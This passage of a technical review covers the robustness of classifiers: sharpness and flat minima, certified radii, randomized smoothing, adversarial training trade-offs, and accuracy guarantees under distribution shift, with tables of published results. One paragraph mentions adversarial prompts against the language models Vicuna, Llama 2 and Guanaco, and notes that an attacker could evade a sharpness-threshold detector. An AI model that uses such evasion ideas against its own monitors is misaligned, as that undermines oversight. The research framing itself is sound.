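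Adversarial training has nearly the opposite effect. Walter and colleagues repeated the rescaling experiment on an adversarially trained ResNet, using an attack that reached 20 times as far. The network kept its answers over much longer distances, and they reported flat stretches about 20 times as wide. But the curvature of its loss was similar, at about 1.0 compared with 0.6 for the ordinary network. They attribute this to the adversarially trained network's lower confidence.

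### Flat regions around wrong answers

Walter and colleagues tracked κ along a stronger, ten-step attack to see what happens beyond the decision boundary. κ rose, peaked around the boundary, then fell almost to zero while the loss stayed high. They call the flat region on the far side the "uncanny valley". κ follows this pattern because its formula includes p(1 − p), which is largest when the network is undecided and shrinks as it becomes confident again, whether or not it is right. Low sharpness therefore doesn't show whether a confident answer is correct.

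The researchers saw a similar rise and fall when they attacked three language models, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco, with adversarial prompts. In a preliminary test, a simple threshold on κ separated ordinary CIFAR-10 images from adversarial ones with 92% accuracy, but the attack wasn't designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knew the threshold could look for wrong answers with more typical sharpness.

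### Flat minima and distribution shift

Another argument for flatness is the flat minima hypothesis, which says that networks whose loss is flat in the weights as a whole should do better on new data. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026), which examines the hypothesis for a newer training algorithm, traces it to a 1997 paper by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber. The idea is that new data shift the loss surface slightly, so weights at the minimum of the training loss are no longer quite at the minimum of the new one. *ZENITH* (2026) derives that if the surface moves by Δ and its greatest curvature is λ, the loss rises by at most about ½λ‖Δ‖². For a displacement of 0.1, this bound is 0.05 when λ is 10 and 0.01 when λ is 2.

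The derivation assumes that the training and test data come from the same source, so the two surfaces have nearly the same shape. A natural shift can change the shape as well, and the argument then doesn't guarantee that a flat minimum stays good.

Curvature also depends on which weights the network uses to compute a given function. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, u and v, and has a loss of (uv − 1)². Its maximum curvature is 4 when u = v = 1 and 200 when u = 10 and v = 0.1, although the model computes the same function in both cases. Relative sharpness was designed to avoid this kind of problem, but Opazo points out that the version in the formula above has a similar flaw. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class leaves all predictions unchanged but can make κ arbitrarily large.

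#### A bound for shifted data

Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, give the hypothesis a more formal basis. They divide the space of possible examples into K cells and let c be the most that the loss can differ between a training example and any other example in its cell. If the loss never exceeds M and there are n training examples, then with probability at least 1 − q,

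loss on shifted data ≤ training loss + M·D + 2c + 3M√((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(2/q)) / n)

D is the sum, over all the cells, of the difference between the share of training examples and the share of shifted examples in each cell. If every example moves but stays within its cell, D is zero. A second theorem shows that c is small when the sharpness in the weights is low, so a flatter network gets a better bound. Unlike an earlier bound used for comparison, this one doesn't get worse as the network grows.

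The second theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and fixed. The bound can also be too loose to be informative. In one of the paper's experiments, n is 500 and K is 1,000, so with q = 0.05 the last term alone is about 5M, five times the largest possible loss. That term falls below M only with more than about 12 training examples per cell.

Zou and colleagues tested the prediction in two settings. In the first, they fitted a linear model to 50 data points, then gradually rotated the true coefficients away from those that generated the training data. Models with a stronger penalty on large coefficients had flatter minima and lost less accuracy. But smaller coefficients help here for a simpler reason, which is that they make wrong predictions less extreme. When the true coefficients have completely reversed, a model that learned the original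 coefficients at half their size has a squared error 44% lower than one that learned them perfectly.

The second test used small networks trained on handwritten digits at several angles of rotation and tested on an angle left out of training. Flatter networks tended to be more accurate on the new angle. This is better evidence, but the shift was mild because the training data included angles on either side of each test angle in the main plot (15° to 60°). The researchers also rescaled the sharpness values of different training methods before plotting them together.

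#### Tests on larger models

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) ran a much broader test in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. They used adaptive sharpness, which is the largest rise in the loss when each weight can change by a small fraction of its own size, such as 0.2%. This measure removes the problem with u and v. It doesn't remove the effect of multiplying the last layer by a constant, so they also tried a version that first divides the scores by their spread across classes.

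The first experiment used 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet with different settings. Without the division, the flattest models tended to make the most errors, both on ordinary test images and on three shifted collections: ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions, ImageNet-Sketch, and ImageNet-A, which contains unaltered photographs that models often misclassify. With the division, sharpness mainly reflected whether a model had been trained with certain techniques and did not predict its accuracy.

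The next group was 72 versions of CLIP, a model pre-trained on far more images than ImageNet contains. All but one had been trained further on ImageNet. The flatter versions consistently did worse on the shifted collections. The likely reason is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. A high rate led to flatter solutions, but it also changed more of the features that had made CLIP robust to shifts. The result shows that choosing the flattest model can mean choosing a less reliable one, but it is not evidence that flatness itself does harm.

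The third group was 50 copies of BERT, a language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They differed only in their random seeds. On one set of unusual sentence pairs, their error rates ranged from 45% to 95%, yet the rank correlation between sharpness and error was at most 0.04 on any test set.

A smaller experiment on CIFAR-10 helps explain why earlier studies had found a link. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation (random alterations to the training images), flatter networks tended to make fewer errors. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was only 0.30 with one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 with the other. The pattern was even less clear on corrupted images. Sharpness may therefore help compare networks trained in nearly the same way, but it is a poor guide to choosing between training methods.

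Later work is consistent with this. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) found that weight decay, data augmentation and even a method designed to find flat minima often led to *sharper* ones. These sharper networks could be more accurate and robust, with confidence that better matched how often they were right. The paper's experiments on simple two-class tasks suggest one reason: a tighter decision boundary can make the minimum sharper even when the network classifies everything correctly.

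### Certificates far from the training data

If flatness can't identify wrong answers, a certificate might seem more promising because it concerns the predicted label. A verifier can check whether that label stays the same around an input without knowing the true label. In *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, Franco, Lorenz and colleagues tested whether a deployed network could use these certificates as a warning system by accepting only certified predictions.

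This worked well on familiar data. The researchers trained small networks on ten classes of German traffic signs. In a typical example, accepting only predictions certified for a small L∞ distance reduced correct predictions from about 90% of all images to 80%, and wrong ones from about 8% to 2%. The share of accepted predictions that were wrong therefore fell from roughly one in twelve to one in forty.

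They then altered the test images. In the table, "separation" is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction is certified to a greater distance than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Both networks are convolutional.

| Test images | Accuracy, ordinary training | Separation, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training | Separation, adversarial training |
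|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.7% | 85.7% | 90.8% | 87.7% |
| Blurred | 91.7% | 79.7% | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Rotated by up to 30° | 63.8% | 69.0% | 71.9% | 77.2% |
| Rescaled to between 0.1 and 1 times the size | 38.6% | 50.9% | 38.6% | 54.4% |

The certificates became less informative as errors became more common. On the rescaled signs, the networks were wrong more than 60% of the time, and the certificates gave almost no indication of which answers to trust.

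#### Why distant inputs are easy to certify

Franco and colleagues also proved that certificates are available for inputs very far from the training data. A ReLU network divides the input space into pieces, and within each piece the scores are linear functions of the input. As an input x is scaled by a growing number α, αx eventually enters one piece and stays there. For almost every x, one class's score then grows faster than all the others, so its lead keeps increasing.

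Suppose there are two classes, the leading class is ahead by 2α − 1 at the input αx, and moving the input by one unit can reduce the lead by at most 4. The distance to the boundary is then (2α − 1)/4, as long as the surrounding ball stays within the same piece. This distance is 0.25 at α = 1 and about 50 at α = 100. Confidence also approaches 100% as α grows, even though αx may no longer resemble anything in the training data. The certificate is valid, but it only guarantees that nearby inputs get the same answer, which may be meaningless.

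Valid pictures can't be this far away, because their pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, and the researchers acknowledge that the situation is unlikely in practice. They therefore also tested certificates on ordinary pictures of unfamiliar things, such as letters shown to a network trained on digits. They compared the certificates with four standard detectors, which use the network's scores or features to identify unfamiliar inputs.

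The certificates usually did worse than the best detector, but they did better for one digit network trained on noisy images when the unfamiliar inputs were handwritten Japanese characters. They did worst, relative to the detectors, on a traffic-sign network trained with outlier exposure, a method that also shows the network unrelated pictures so that it learns to give them low confidence. The standard detectors scored about 98% or higher at separating CIFAR-10 photographs from traffic signs, where 50% is guessing. The certificates scored 19%, which means that the photographs usually had larger certified distances than the signs.

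Franco and colleagues see this as confirmation of their theorem, but the photographs are within the normal pixel range, so the cause may be different. A network that has learned to give similar scores to every class on unfamiliar pictures may have scores that barely change from one such picture to the next. One class still scores slightly higher, and it can stay ahead over a long distance. If so, these are wide regions with low confidence, unlike the confident wrong answers Walter and colleagues found. A detector that checks confidence would catch them, but a certificate would not.

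Certificates are also slow to compute. On the largest network, verifying 1,000 images took about 20 minutes for each distance tested. Franco and colleagues recommend using certificates together with a detector for unfamiliar inputs.

### Comparing the regions near an input

Schwinn, Bungert and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robustness against Real-World and Worst-Case Distribution Shifts through Decision Region Quantification*, use stability in a different way. They don't ask whether the predicted label is stable enough to trust. Their method, DRQ, compares it with the other labels available nearby and chooses the most stable one. The idea is that noise or blur may have pushed an image into a small pocket of the wrong class that lies inside or next to a larger region of the right one. DRQ works with an existing network and needs no further training:

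1. *Calibration.* Find the nearest input that the network confidently assigns to a different class. The distance to it sets the size of the neighbourhood to search.
2. *Exploration.* For each class, find the input in this neighbourhood that the network most confidently assigns to that class.
3. *Quantification.* Around each of these inputs, search within half the first distance for the point where confidence in the class is lowest. Choose the class for which this lowest value is highest.

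For example, suppose a noisy picture of a dog gets the label "cat". The most cat-like input nearby has a confidence of 0.80, but this drops to 0.15 within the final search distance. The most dog-like input has a confidence of 0.90, which never drops below 0.60, so DRQ changes the answer to "dog".

The searches use the same methods as adversarial attacks, and the table shows their effect on accuracy. The corrupted images are at the highest severity. The first network in each CIFAR-10 pair had adversarial training in L∞, and the other networks were trained with strong data augmentation. DRQ measured distance in L∞ for the adversarially trained networks and in L2 for the others.

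| Test images | Training | Ordinary prediction | DRQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | Adversarial | 66.4% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | Augmentation | 81.3% | 81.9% |
| ImageNet, corrupted | Augmentation | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| ImageNet-R | Augmentation | 46.8% | 47.0% |
| CIFAR-10, rotated by up to 20° | Adversarial | 43.7% | 61.3% |
| CIFAR-10, rotated by up to 20° | Augmentation | 74.9% | 87.7% |

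The improvements are large for rotations but small for corruptions and for ImageNet-R, the only natural shift in the table. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed. The choice of norm matters, since the other one reduced accuracy in three of the tests on corrupted images and ImageNet-R. The searches for the best and worst points also need to be thorough. When Schwinn and colleagues replaced both with random sampling, the 2-point gain on corrupted CIFAR-10 images disappeared.

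DRQ assumes that correct answers are more stable than nearby wrong ones. This seems to hold best for networks that are already fairly robust. DRQ made little difference on networks trained with neither adversarial training nor strong augmentation. The neighbourhoods found in the calibration step were orders of magnitude smaller for these networks than for adversarially trained ones, and the researchers suggest that a network needs some initial robustness for DRQ to help.

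An adversary can also violate the assumption by looking for a wrong answer that is itself stable. Schwinn and colleagues designed two attacks that do this. For one adversarially trained network, DRQ still raised accuracy under the strongest combination of attacks from 43.4% to 48.5%. For the CIFAR-10 network trained with augmentation, accuracy was 0% with or without DRQ.

The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Exploration and quantification each take about 20 attack steps per class, so one CIFAR-10 picture needs around 400 steps. Each step runs the network forwards and backwards, while an ordinary prediction needs only one forward run. For ImageNet, the researchers considered only the ten highest-scoring classes. That shortcut is reasonable for fog or blur, but an adversary could defeat it by pushing the correct class out of the top ten.

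## How training and smoothing trade accuracy for width

The two main ways to widen a classifier's robustness regions are randomized smoothing and adversarial training. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, and the noise level controls the width. Adversarial training changes the network itself by training it on attacked inputs, and the size of the attacks, called the budget, controls the width. Raising the noise level or the budget usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

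### How randomized smoothing certifies a radius

The most widely used procedure comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It turns any classifier, called the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier with a certificate in L2. For an input x and a noise level s, it works as follows:

1. Make 100 copies of x and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every number in each copy. Run the base classifier on the copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
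2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many receive the candidate label.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound p on the probability that a noisy copy receives this label. At an error level of 0.001, the bound is too high at most once in a thousand times.
4. If p is above one half, return the label and the certified radius below. Otherwise, abstain.

certified radius = s × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The formula follows from a worst-case argument. When an adversary moves the input by a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The answer stays the same if more than half of the moved cloud still receives the original label.

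1. Consider every base classifier that gives the label to a share p of the original cloud. The one that loses the most votes after the move has a flat boundary perpendicular to the move.
2. For a flat boundary to leave a share p of the cloud on the right side, it has to be sΦ⁻¹(p) away from x.
3. After the move, the distance to the boundary is sΦ⁻¹(p) − r, so the label's share of the votes is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/s).
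4. This share is above one half exactly when r < sΦ⁻¹(p).

A real boundary is rarely this unfavourable, so the true radius can be larger. But Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius can be certified from the vote shares alone.

With s = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58. With s = 1, the radius is 0.84 if p is 0.80, but only 0.25 if p is 0.60, and p has to be at least 0.72 to match the radius of 0.58. More noise therefore widens the certified region only if the base classifier still classifies enough of the noisy copies correctly. For this reason, developers usually train the base classifier on noisy images.

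### The ceiling set by sampling

Even if all n copies receive the same label, p may be less than 1. The lower bound on p at an error level of 0.001 is then 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 copies this is 0.99993, which gives a certified radius of about 3.8 times s. This maximum radius grows very slowly with more sampling, from 3.2 times s with 10,000 copies to about 4.3 times s with a million.

With 100,000 copies, a classifier smoothed at s = 0.25 can't have a certified radius above 0.95, and the limit at s = 0.5 is 1.9. Measured profiles drop to zero at these distances even if the true regions extend further. Certifying an image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 copies, but the classifier abstained on 12% of the images.

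### Profiles that cross

Certified accuracy at distance r is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. It is a lower bound on the robustness profile S(r), at the stated confidence. Cohen and colleagues measured it on CIFAR-10 at four noise levels:

| Noise level s | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
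| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

Every pair of rows crosses, as the profiles of the hypothetical models A and B do. The sampling ceiling explains some of the zeros but not all of the crossings. For example, a distance of 0.75 is below the ceiling for s = 0.25, but that row already has lower accuracy than the rows for both higher noise levels.

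Newer systems first clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, and then classify the result. They can therefore use a large pretrained classifier that was never trained on noisy inputs. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) tested such a system on ImageNet. The table compares this system with the 2019 classifiers.

| Classifier | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
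|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, s = 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% |
| 2019, s = 1.0 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% |
| With denoiser, s = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| With denoiser, s = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| With denoiser, s chosen for each image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The denoiser raised the whole profile at each noise level, but the profiles for the two noise levels still cross. The method in the last row is meant to remove the need to choose between them. A second smoothed network selects the noise level for each image, and its certificate guarantees that the selection stays the same for any altered copy within a certain distance. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' certified radii. Unlike ANCER, this method doesn't need a memory of earlier inputs.

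In Sun and colleagues' results, choosing the noise for each image gives a usable certificate over a longer range than a fixed s = 0.5 does, but does somewhat worse in the middle of that range. On ImageNet, the method is slightly worse than a fixed s = 0.5 up to a distance of 1.5, and at 2.0 it is worse than a fixed s = 1.0. On CIFAR-10, a fixed s = 0.5 also did better at distances of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.25. Sun and colleagues describe the result as strong performance at both small and large radii that no single noise level can match, but their figures support a more modest conclusion. The method also took 60% longer, at 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image.

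In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) report some of the highest recent figures. Denoisers make mistakes, so they searched for noise whose imperfect removal most misled the classifier, and trained the classifier on the results. On ImageNet, one version was 79% accurate on unaltered images, 74% at a distance of 0.5 and 56% at 1.5. A version for larger distances was 68% accurate on unaltered images and 29% at 3.0, where the best 2019 classifier had 12%. These percentages come from only 100 images, so each could be off by about nine points. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) replaced the separate denoiser and classifier with a single network. This cut the computation needed for prediction by a factor of 85 on average and raised certified accuracy,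 most of all at larger distances.

### Classes that disappear

Smoothing reduces accuracy more for some classes than for others. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2021) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on noisy images and smoothed them at the same noise level. The table shows the accuracy for the worst and best classes, and the average certified radius both with misclassified images counted as zero and with them excluded.

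| Noise level s | Worst class | Best class | Average radius, all images | Average radius, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 2.00 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 0.38 | 1.40 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 0.32 | 1.80 |

The noisiest classifier looks the most robust in the last column, but it almost always fails to recognise one of the ten classes. In one comparison at s = 1.00, accuracy was 22% for cats and 68% for ships.

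Smoothing gives each point the label most common in the noise around it, so a small decision region surrounded by another class shrinks. Suppose a class occupies an interval of width 2w, and everything outside belongs to a second class. Even at the interval's centre, the share of noisy copies that stay inside is 2Φ(w/s) − 1, where s is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise. Once s is more than about 1.5 times w, this share falls below one half and the smoothed classifier never predicts the class.

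The problem is worse in high dimensions because noise of the same level is much longer. If the region is a ball of radius 10 in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, a noise level of about 0.18 is enough to erase it. This does not depend on the number of training examples. Even a common class can vanish if its region is compact, whereas a region that extends indefinitely in some directions may only shrink.

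Training on noise reduces the problem, but Mohapatra and colleagues show that it does not necessarily solve it, because it minimises the average loss on single noisy copies, whereas the smoothed classifier answers by a vote over many. The effect is extreme without noise training. When they smoothed an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at s = 0.5, it came close to giving every image the same label, with an accuracy of 0% on at least eight of the ten classes and 98% on one.

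### The case against the average certified radius

Researchers often summarise a certified profile by its average certified radius, which is the mean over the test set with every wrong answer counted as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) calls for abandoning this metric. It reviews ten papers that claimed the best results with a customised model, and finds that seven based the claim on this average alone, without an improvement at every radius.

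They first object that a useless classifier can score arbitrarily high. If a classifier always gives the same answer, that answer wins every vote unanimously, so only the sampling ceiling limits the certified radius, and that ceiling rises without bound as the number of copies grows.

For example, take a test set with two equally common classes and a noise level of 1. A constant classifier is right on half of the inputs. A second classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies of every input correctly, so its majority vote is right on every input. With 50 noisy copies per input, the constant classifier has the higher average certified radius, 0.565 against 0.544. The second classifier leads with 100 copies, 0.756 against 0.750, but the constant classifier leads again with 200, 0.913 against 0.909, and stays ahead as the number of copies grows. With 100,000 copies, its average is about 1.9, while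 the second classifier's can never exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9), or about 1.28.

The average also gives far more weight to easy inputs. At s = 1, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7 to an input's radius, as much as raising p from 0 to 0.76. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.4 adds nothing, because the smoothed classifier still doesn't output the right label. A face recognition system could therefore have a high average radius and still consistently fail on certain people.

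Sun and colleagues tested whether this bias could explain published progress by modifying ordinary noise training to favour easy inputs. They discarded training images that the network usually misclassified when noise was added, and repeated the remaining images more often if their certified radii were larger. They also searched for noise of the usual length that would cause a mistake. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at s = 0.5.

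| Training | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise training | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% | 0.562 |
| Discarding and repeating images | 68.5% | 51.0% | 32.4% | 16.7% | 0.672 |
| All three changes | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% | 0.760 |

With all three changes, the average radius was higher than that of any earlier method in the comparison, but accuracy on unaltered images was more than nine points lower than with ordinary noise training. Certified accuracy at long distances did improve, and the researchers acknowledge that the field has made progress. Still, a user who expects only small changes to the images would be worse off with the classifier that has the highest average radius.

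They propose two replacements. If all papers use the same number of noisy copies and the same error level, they should report the best certified accuracy at each radius across noise levels. If those settings vary, papers should report the distribution of p over the test inputs, estimated from many copies. For a given noise level, this distribution determines certified accuracy at every radius. At s = 0.5, for instance, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 is the share of inputs whose correct label has a p of at least Φ(1), or 0.84.

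The distribution of p is the more useful of the two for choosing a classifier. The best values at each radius in the 2019 CIFAR-10 results include 83% at r = 0 and 14% at r = 1.5, but no single classifier achieves both, because they come from noise levels of 0.12 and 1.00 respectively.

### The budget in adversarial training

Adversarial training has a similar setting, the budget ε, the largest change the training attack can make to an input. Cohen and colleagues compare the effect of their noise levels to a finding by Tsipras and colleagues that adversarially trained networks with higher robust accuracy tend to be less accurate on unaltered inputs. The PRBench results for CIFAR-10 show the same pattern.

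A simplified version of an example by Tsipras and colleagues shows how the budget can cause this. Each input has one strong feature, either 1 or −1, that indicates the correct class 95% of the time. It also has 3,000 weak features, each of which is mostly noise, with a standard deviation of 1, but leans towards the correct class by 0.05 on average. One classifier uses only the strong feature, and another uses only the average of the weak ones. An attacker can change every feature by up to ε.

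| Budget ε | Accuracy with weak features | Accuracy with strong feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7% | 95.0% |
| 0.01 | 98.6% | 95.0% |
| 0.02 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 0.03 | 86.3% | 95.0% |
| 0.05 | 50.0% | 95.0% |

The weak features are better up to a budget of 0.02. Above that, adversarial training favours the strong feature, and accuracy on unaltered inputs drops from 99.7% to 95%. More training would not recover the lost accuracy, because the attacker can cancel the weak features, even though they are informative.

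*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proves a related result about training data in a two-class model. If the perturbation budget is larger than the informative feature in the hard examples, adding more of them to the training set raises clean accuracy on hard test inputs but lowers robust accuracy on them. This tradeoff need not appear at small budgets.

Experiments by Bosman and colleagues also suggest that a moderate budget can be harmless. Their digit classifier became more accurate with a budget of 0.2 and less accurate with one of 0.3, but the type of attack also changed, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the budget from that of the attack.

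The distance between classes sets a firmer limit, because once the perturbation budget exceeds half of that distance, adversarial training can require two different labels for the same input. The distances that Risse and colleagues measured put the limit at about 34/255 in L∞ for CIFAR-10, but only 9/255 for traffic signs. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is therefore far below the limit for CIFAR-10 but close to the limit for traffic signs.

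These limits depend on the closest pair in each dataset, so a budget above them might cause a conflict for only a few examples. A larger dataset could also contain a closer pair.

### An experiment with constant pixels

Researchers have also studied the trade-off in reverse, by raising accuracy and measuring the effect on robustness. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, spread out the pixels of CIFAR-10 images and filled the gaps with constant-valued pixels. In their main experiment, one pixel in 25 came from the original image. The accuracy of a ResNet-18 rose from 90.47% to 95.63%, but its accuracy under a PGD attack of size 8/255 fell from 0.07% to zero.

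The attacker could change the added pixels as well as the original ones. When the researchers reset the added pixels to their constant value after the attack, accuracy recovered to 88.11%. They conclude that the network had gained accuracy by making its loss very steep along the added directions. This fits Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's explanation, since the added pixels never vary in the training data.

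The experiment is good evidence that attacks exploit unused directions, but weak evidence that increasing accuracy reduces robustness. The original network already had almost no robustness at this distance, so measuring the two profiles at smaller distances would have been more informative. The attacks also differed in strength, because the same L∞ limit allows an L2 change five times as long when there are 25 times as many pixels to change. The 88.11% figure does not measure real robustness, because the attacker did not know about the reset.

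Other versions of the experiment cast doubt on the proposed link. Across different spacings of the original pixels, accuracy on unaltered images stayed between 94.5% and 95.8%, but accuracy after the reset ranged from 0.01% to 88.11%. The gain in accuracy therefore did not depend on confining the attack to the added pixels. The baseline was also low, since the standard ResNet-18 in PRBench reached 94.9% without any added pixels. The network's first layer skips every other position, so spreading out a small image may simply have helped it use more of the detail.

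### Whether the trade is necessary

Some of the trade-off is unavoidable, because the distance between classes limits how robust an accurate classifier can be. Smoothing has a similar limit, because strong enough noise makes pictures of different classes indistinguishable. The example with weak features shows that accuracy and robustness can also conflict for smaller perturbations, if part of the information about the class is spread thinly over many pixels. Mohapatra and colleagues also cite several impossibility results on combining accuracy with large certificates.

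The opposing view is that current methods cause the loss of accuracy. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the measured CIFAR-10 images from different classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust on all of them. A rule that gives every point the label of the nearest stored image would achieve this. But that rule is not guaranteed to be accurate or robust on new images, so the distance between classes does not show that a network can learn a boundary that generalises.

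Better evidence comes from methods that widened the profile with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Sun and colleagues raised certified accuracy at a distance of 1.0 from 23.7% to 32.4% by discarding hard images and repeating easy ones, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by only 0.2 points. At s = 1.0, however, the same two changes lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2.7 points. On ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues improved on the previous denoising method on unaltered images and at every distance they tested. On CIFAR-10, their method was more accurate than its predecessor at distances of 0.5 and above but less accurate on unaltered images (75.2%, compared with 79.0%).

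Larger networks probably account for much of the progress since 2019. The ImageNet system with a denoiser has 857 million parameters in its two networks, many times more than the ResNet-50 used in 2019, and von Berg and colleagues showed that stable classifiers need many parameters. A given width now requires a smaller loss of accuracy, and nobody has shown that CIFAR-10 at 8/255 requires any loss. But even the newest systems need a chosen noise level, and their profiles still cross, so anyone choosing among existing classifiers has to trade accuracy for width, whether or not the trade is necessary in principle.

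## The argument from wide regions to reliability under shift

People who accept lower accuracy on unaltered inputs to get wider robustness regions usually expect better accuracy once the data change. They reason that if a shift moves an input by less than its robustness radius, the model's answer is still correct. This is true under five premises, each of which can fail.

1. *Each new input is a displaced copy of a familiar one.* A new photograph from another city has no original, and pairing it with an old photograph of the same kind of object usually gives a very long distance. Model B's largest radius, an L2 distance of 2, corresponds to changing every number in a CIFAR-10 picture by only nine brightness steps out of 255.
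2. *The displacement is shorter than the radius.* Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically moves a CIFAR-10 picture by 5.5, which is further than any radius in model A or B.
3. *Displacement and radius use the same norm.* A change of 0.03 to every number in the picture looks safe beside an L2 radius of 0.5, but its L2 length is 1.66.
4. *The true label stays the same.* A large enough change can turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another. Labels can also change while the inputs stay put. If a clinic lowers the blood pressure at which it diagnoses hypertension, some patients' correct label changes although their readings do not.
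5. *The radii come from representative inputs.* As Mohapatra and colleagues found, a smoothed classifier can be much worse at recognising cats than ships. A profile averaged over all classes would then be too optimistic for someone who mostly photographs cats.

### When every input moves a little

Suppose all five premises hold and no input moves by more than s. The guarantee then takes three steps:

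1. For a share S(s) of the old inputs, the model gives the correct label everywhere within distance s.
2. The displaced copy of such an input is within distance s, so the model gives it the same label.
3. The true label hasn't changed, so the answer is still correct.

accuracy on the shifted data ≥ S(s)

Models A and B both have a guarantee of 76% at s = 0.1. Beyond that distance, B's guarantee is higher (64% against 19% at s = 0.4).

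The profile has to come from proofs or certificates, since one based on attacks may be too high.

An adversary who knows the model can push accuracy down to S(s), so no better guarantee is possible from s and the profile alone. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, states this for whole distributions and shows that ordinary robustness within a fixed distance corresponds to a limit on the largest displacement. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) applies the same kind of limit to conformal prediction, a method that sets a threshold intended to cover a stated share of new cases. The method allows for the shift by adding the shift's maximum size to the threshold.

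### When only some inputs move

In many settings most inputs arrive unchanged and a few are badly degraded. Suppose a share p of the inputs, chosen at random, moves by 0.4 and the rest don't move at all. The guaranteed accuracies are

model A: 0.95(1 − p) + 0.19p = 0.95 − 0.76p

model B: 0.80(1 − p) + 0.64p = 0.80 − 0.16p

A's guarantee stays higher until p reaches 25%, when both are again 76%. The average displacement is then 0.25 × 0.4, or 0.1, the same as in the previous case. The two averages match because both profiles are straight lines. If the size of the displacement is independent of the radius, the guarantee is the average of S over all displacements, and when S is a straight line, that depends only on the average displacement.

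The rule fails once some displacements are longer than A's largest radius of 0.5, because A's guarantee for those inputs is zero and can't fall further. If the affected inputs move by 2 or more, neither model guarantees anything about them, and A has the higher guarantee for every p below 100%. Rare but extreme shifts therefore favour A's sharp, narrow profile.

The 25% figure also assumes that the affected inputs are a random sample. An adversary would choose the inputs that a change of 0.4 can push into an error, which make up 16% of all inputs for B and 76% for A. A's guarantee is then 95% minus p, while B's stops falling at 64%, so the two are equal at p = 31%.

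### When only the average displacement is known

Sometimes nobody knows how far any particular input moved, but there is a limit W on the average. A weaker guarantee still holds. For any distance r, at most a share W/r of the inputs can have moved further than r, since otherwise the average would exceed W. A new input can be misclassified only if its original was not robust within r or if it moved further than r. The first group is a share 1 − S(r) and the second is at most W/r, so

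accuracy on the shifted data ≥ S(r) − W/r, for every r above zero

One can choose the r that gives the highest value. For model B with W = 0.1, r = 0.25 gives 0.70 − 0.40 = 30%, r = 0.5 gives 0.60 − 0.20 = 40%, and r = 1 gives 0.40 − 0.10 = 30%, so the best choice is 0.5. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026), which estimates the states that a moving system can reach, adds a similar term to its guarantee under shift. That term depends on the ratio of the shift's size to an adversarial radius.

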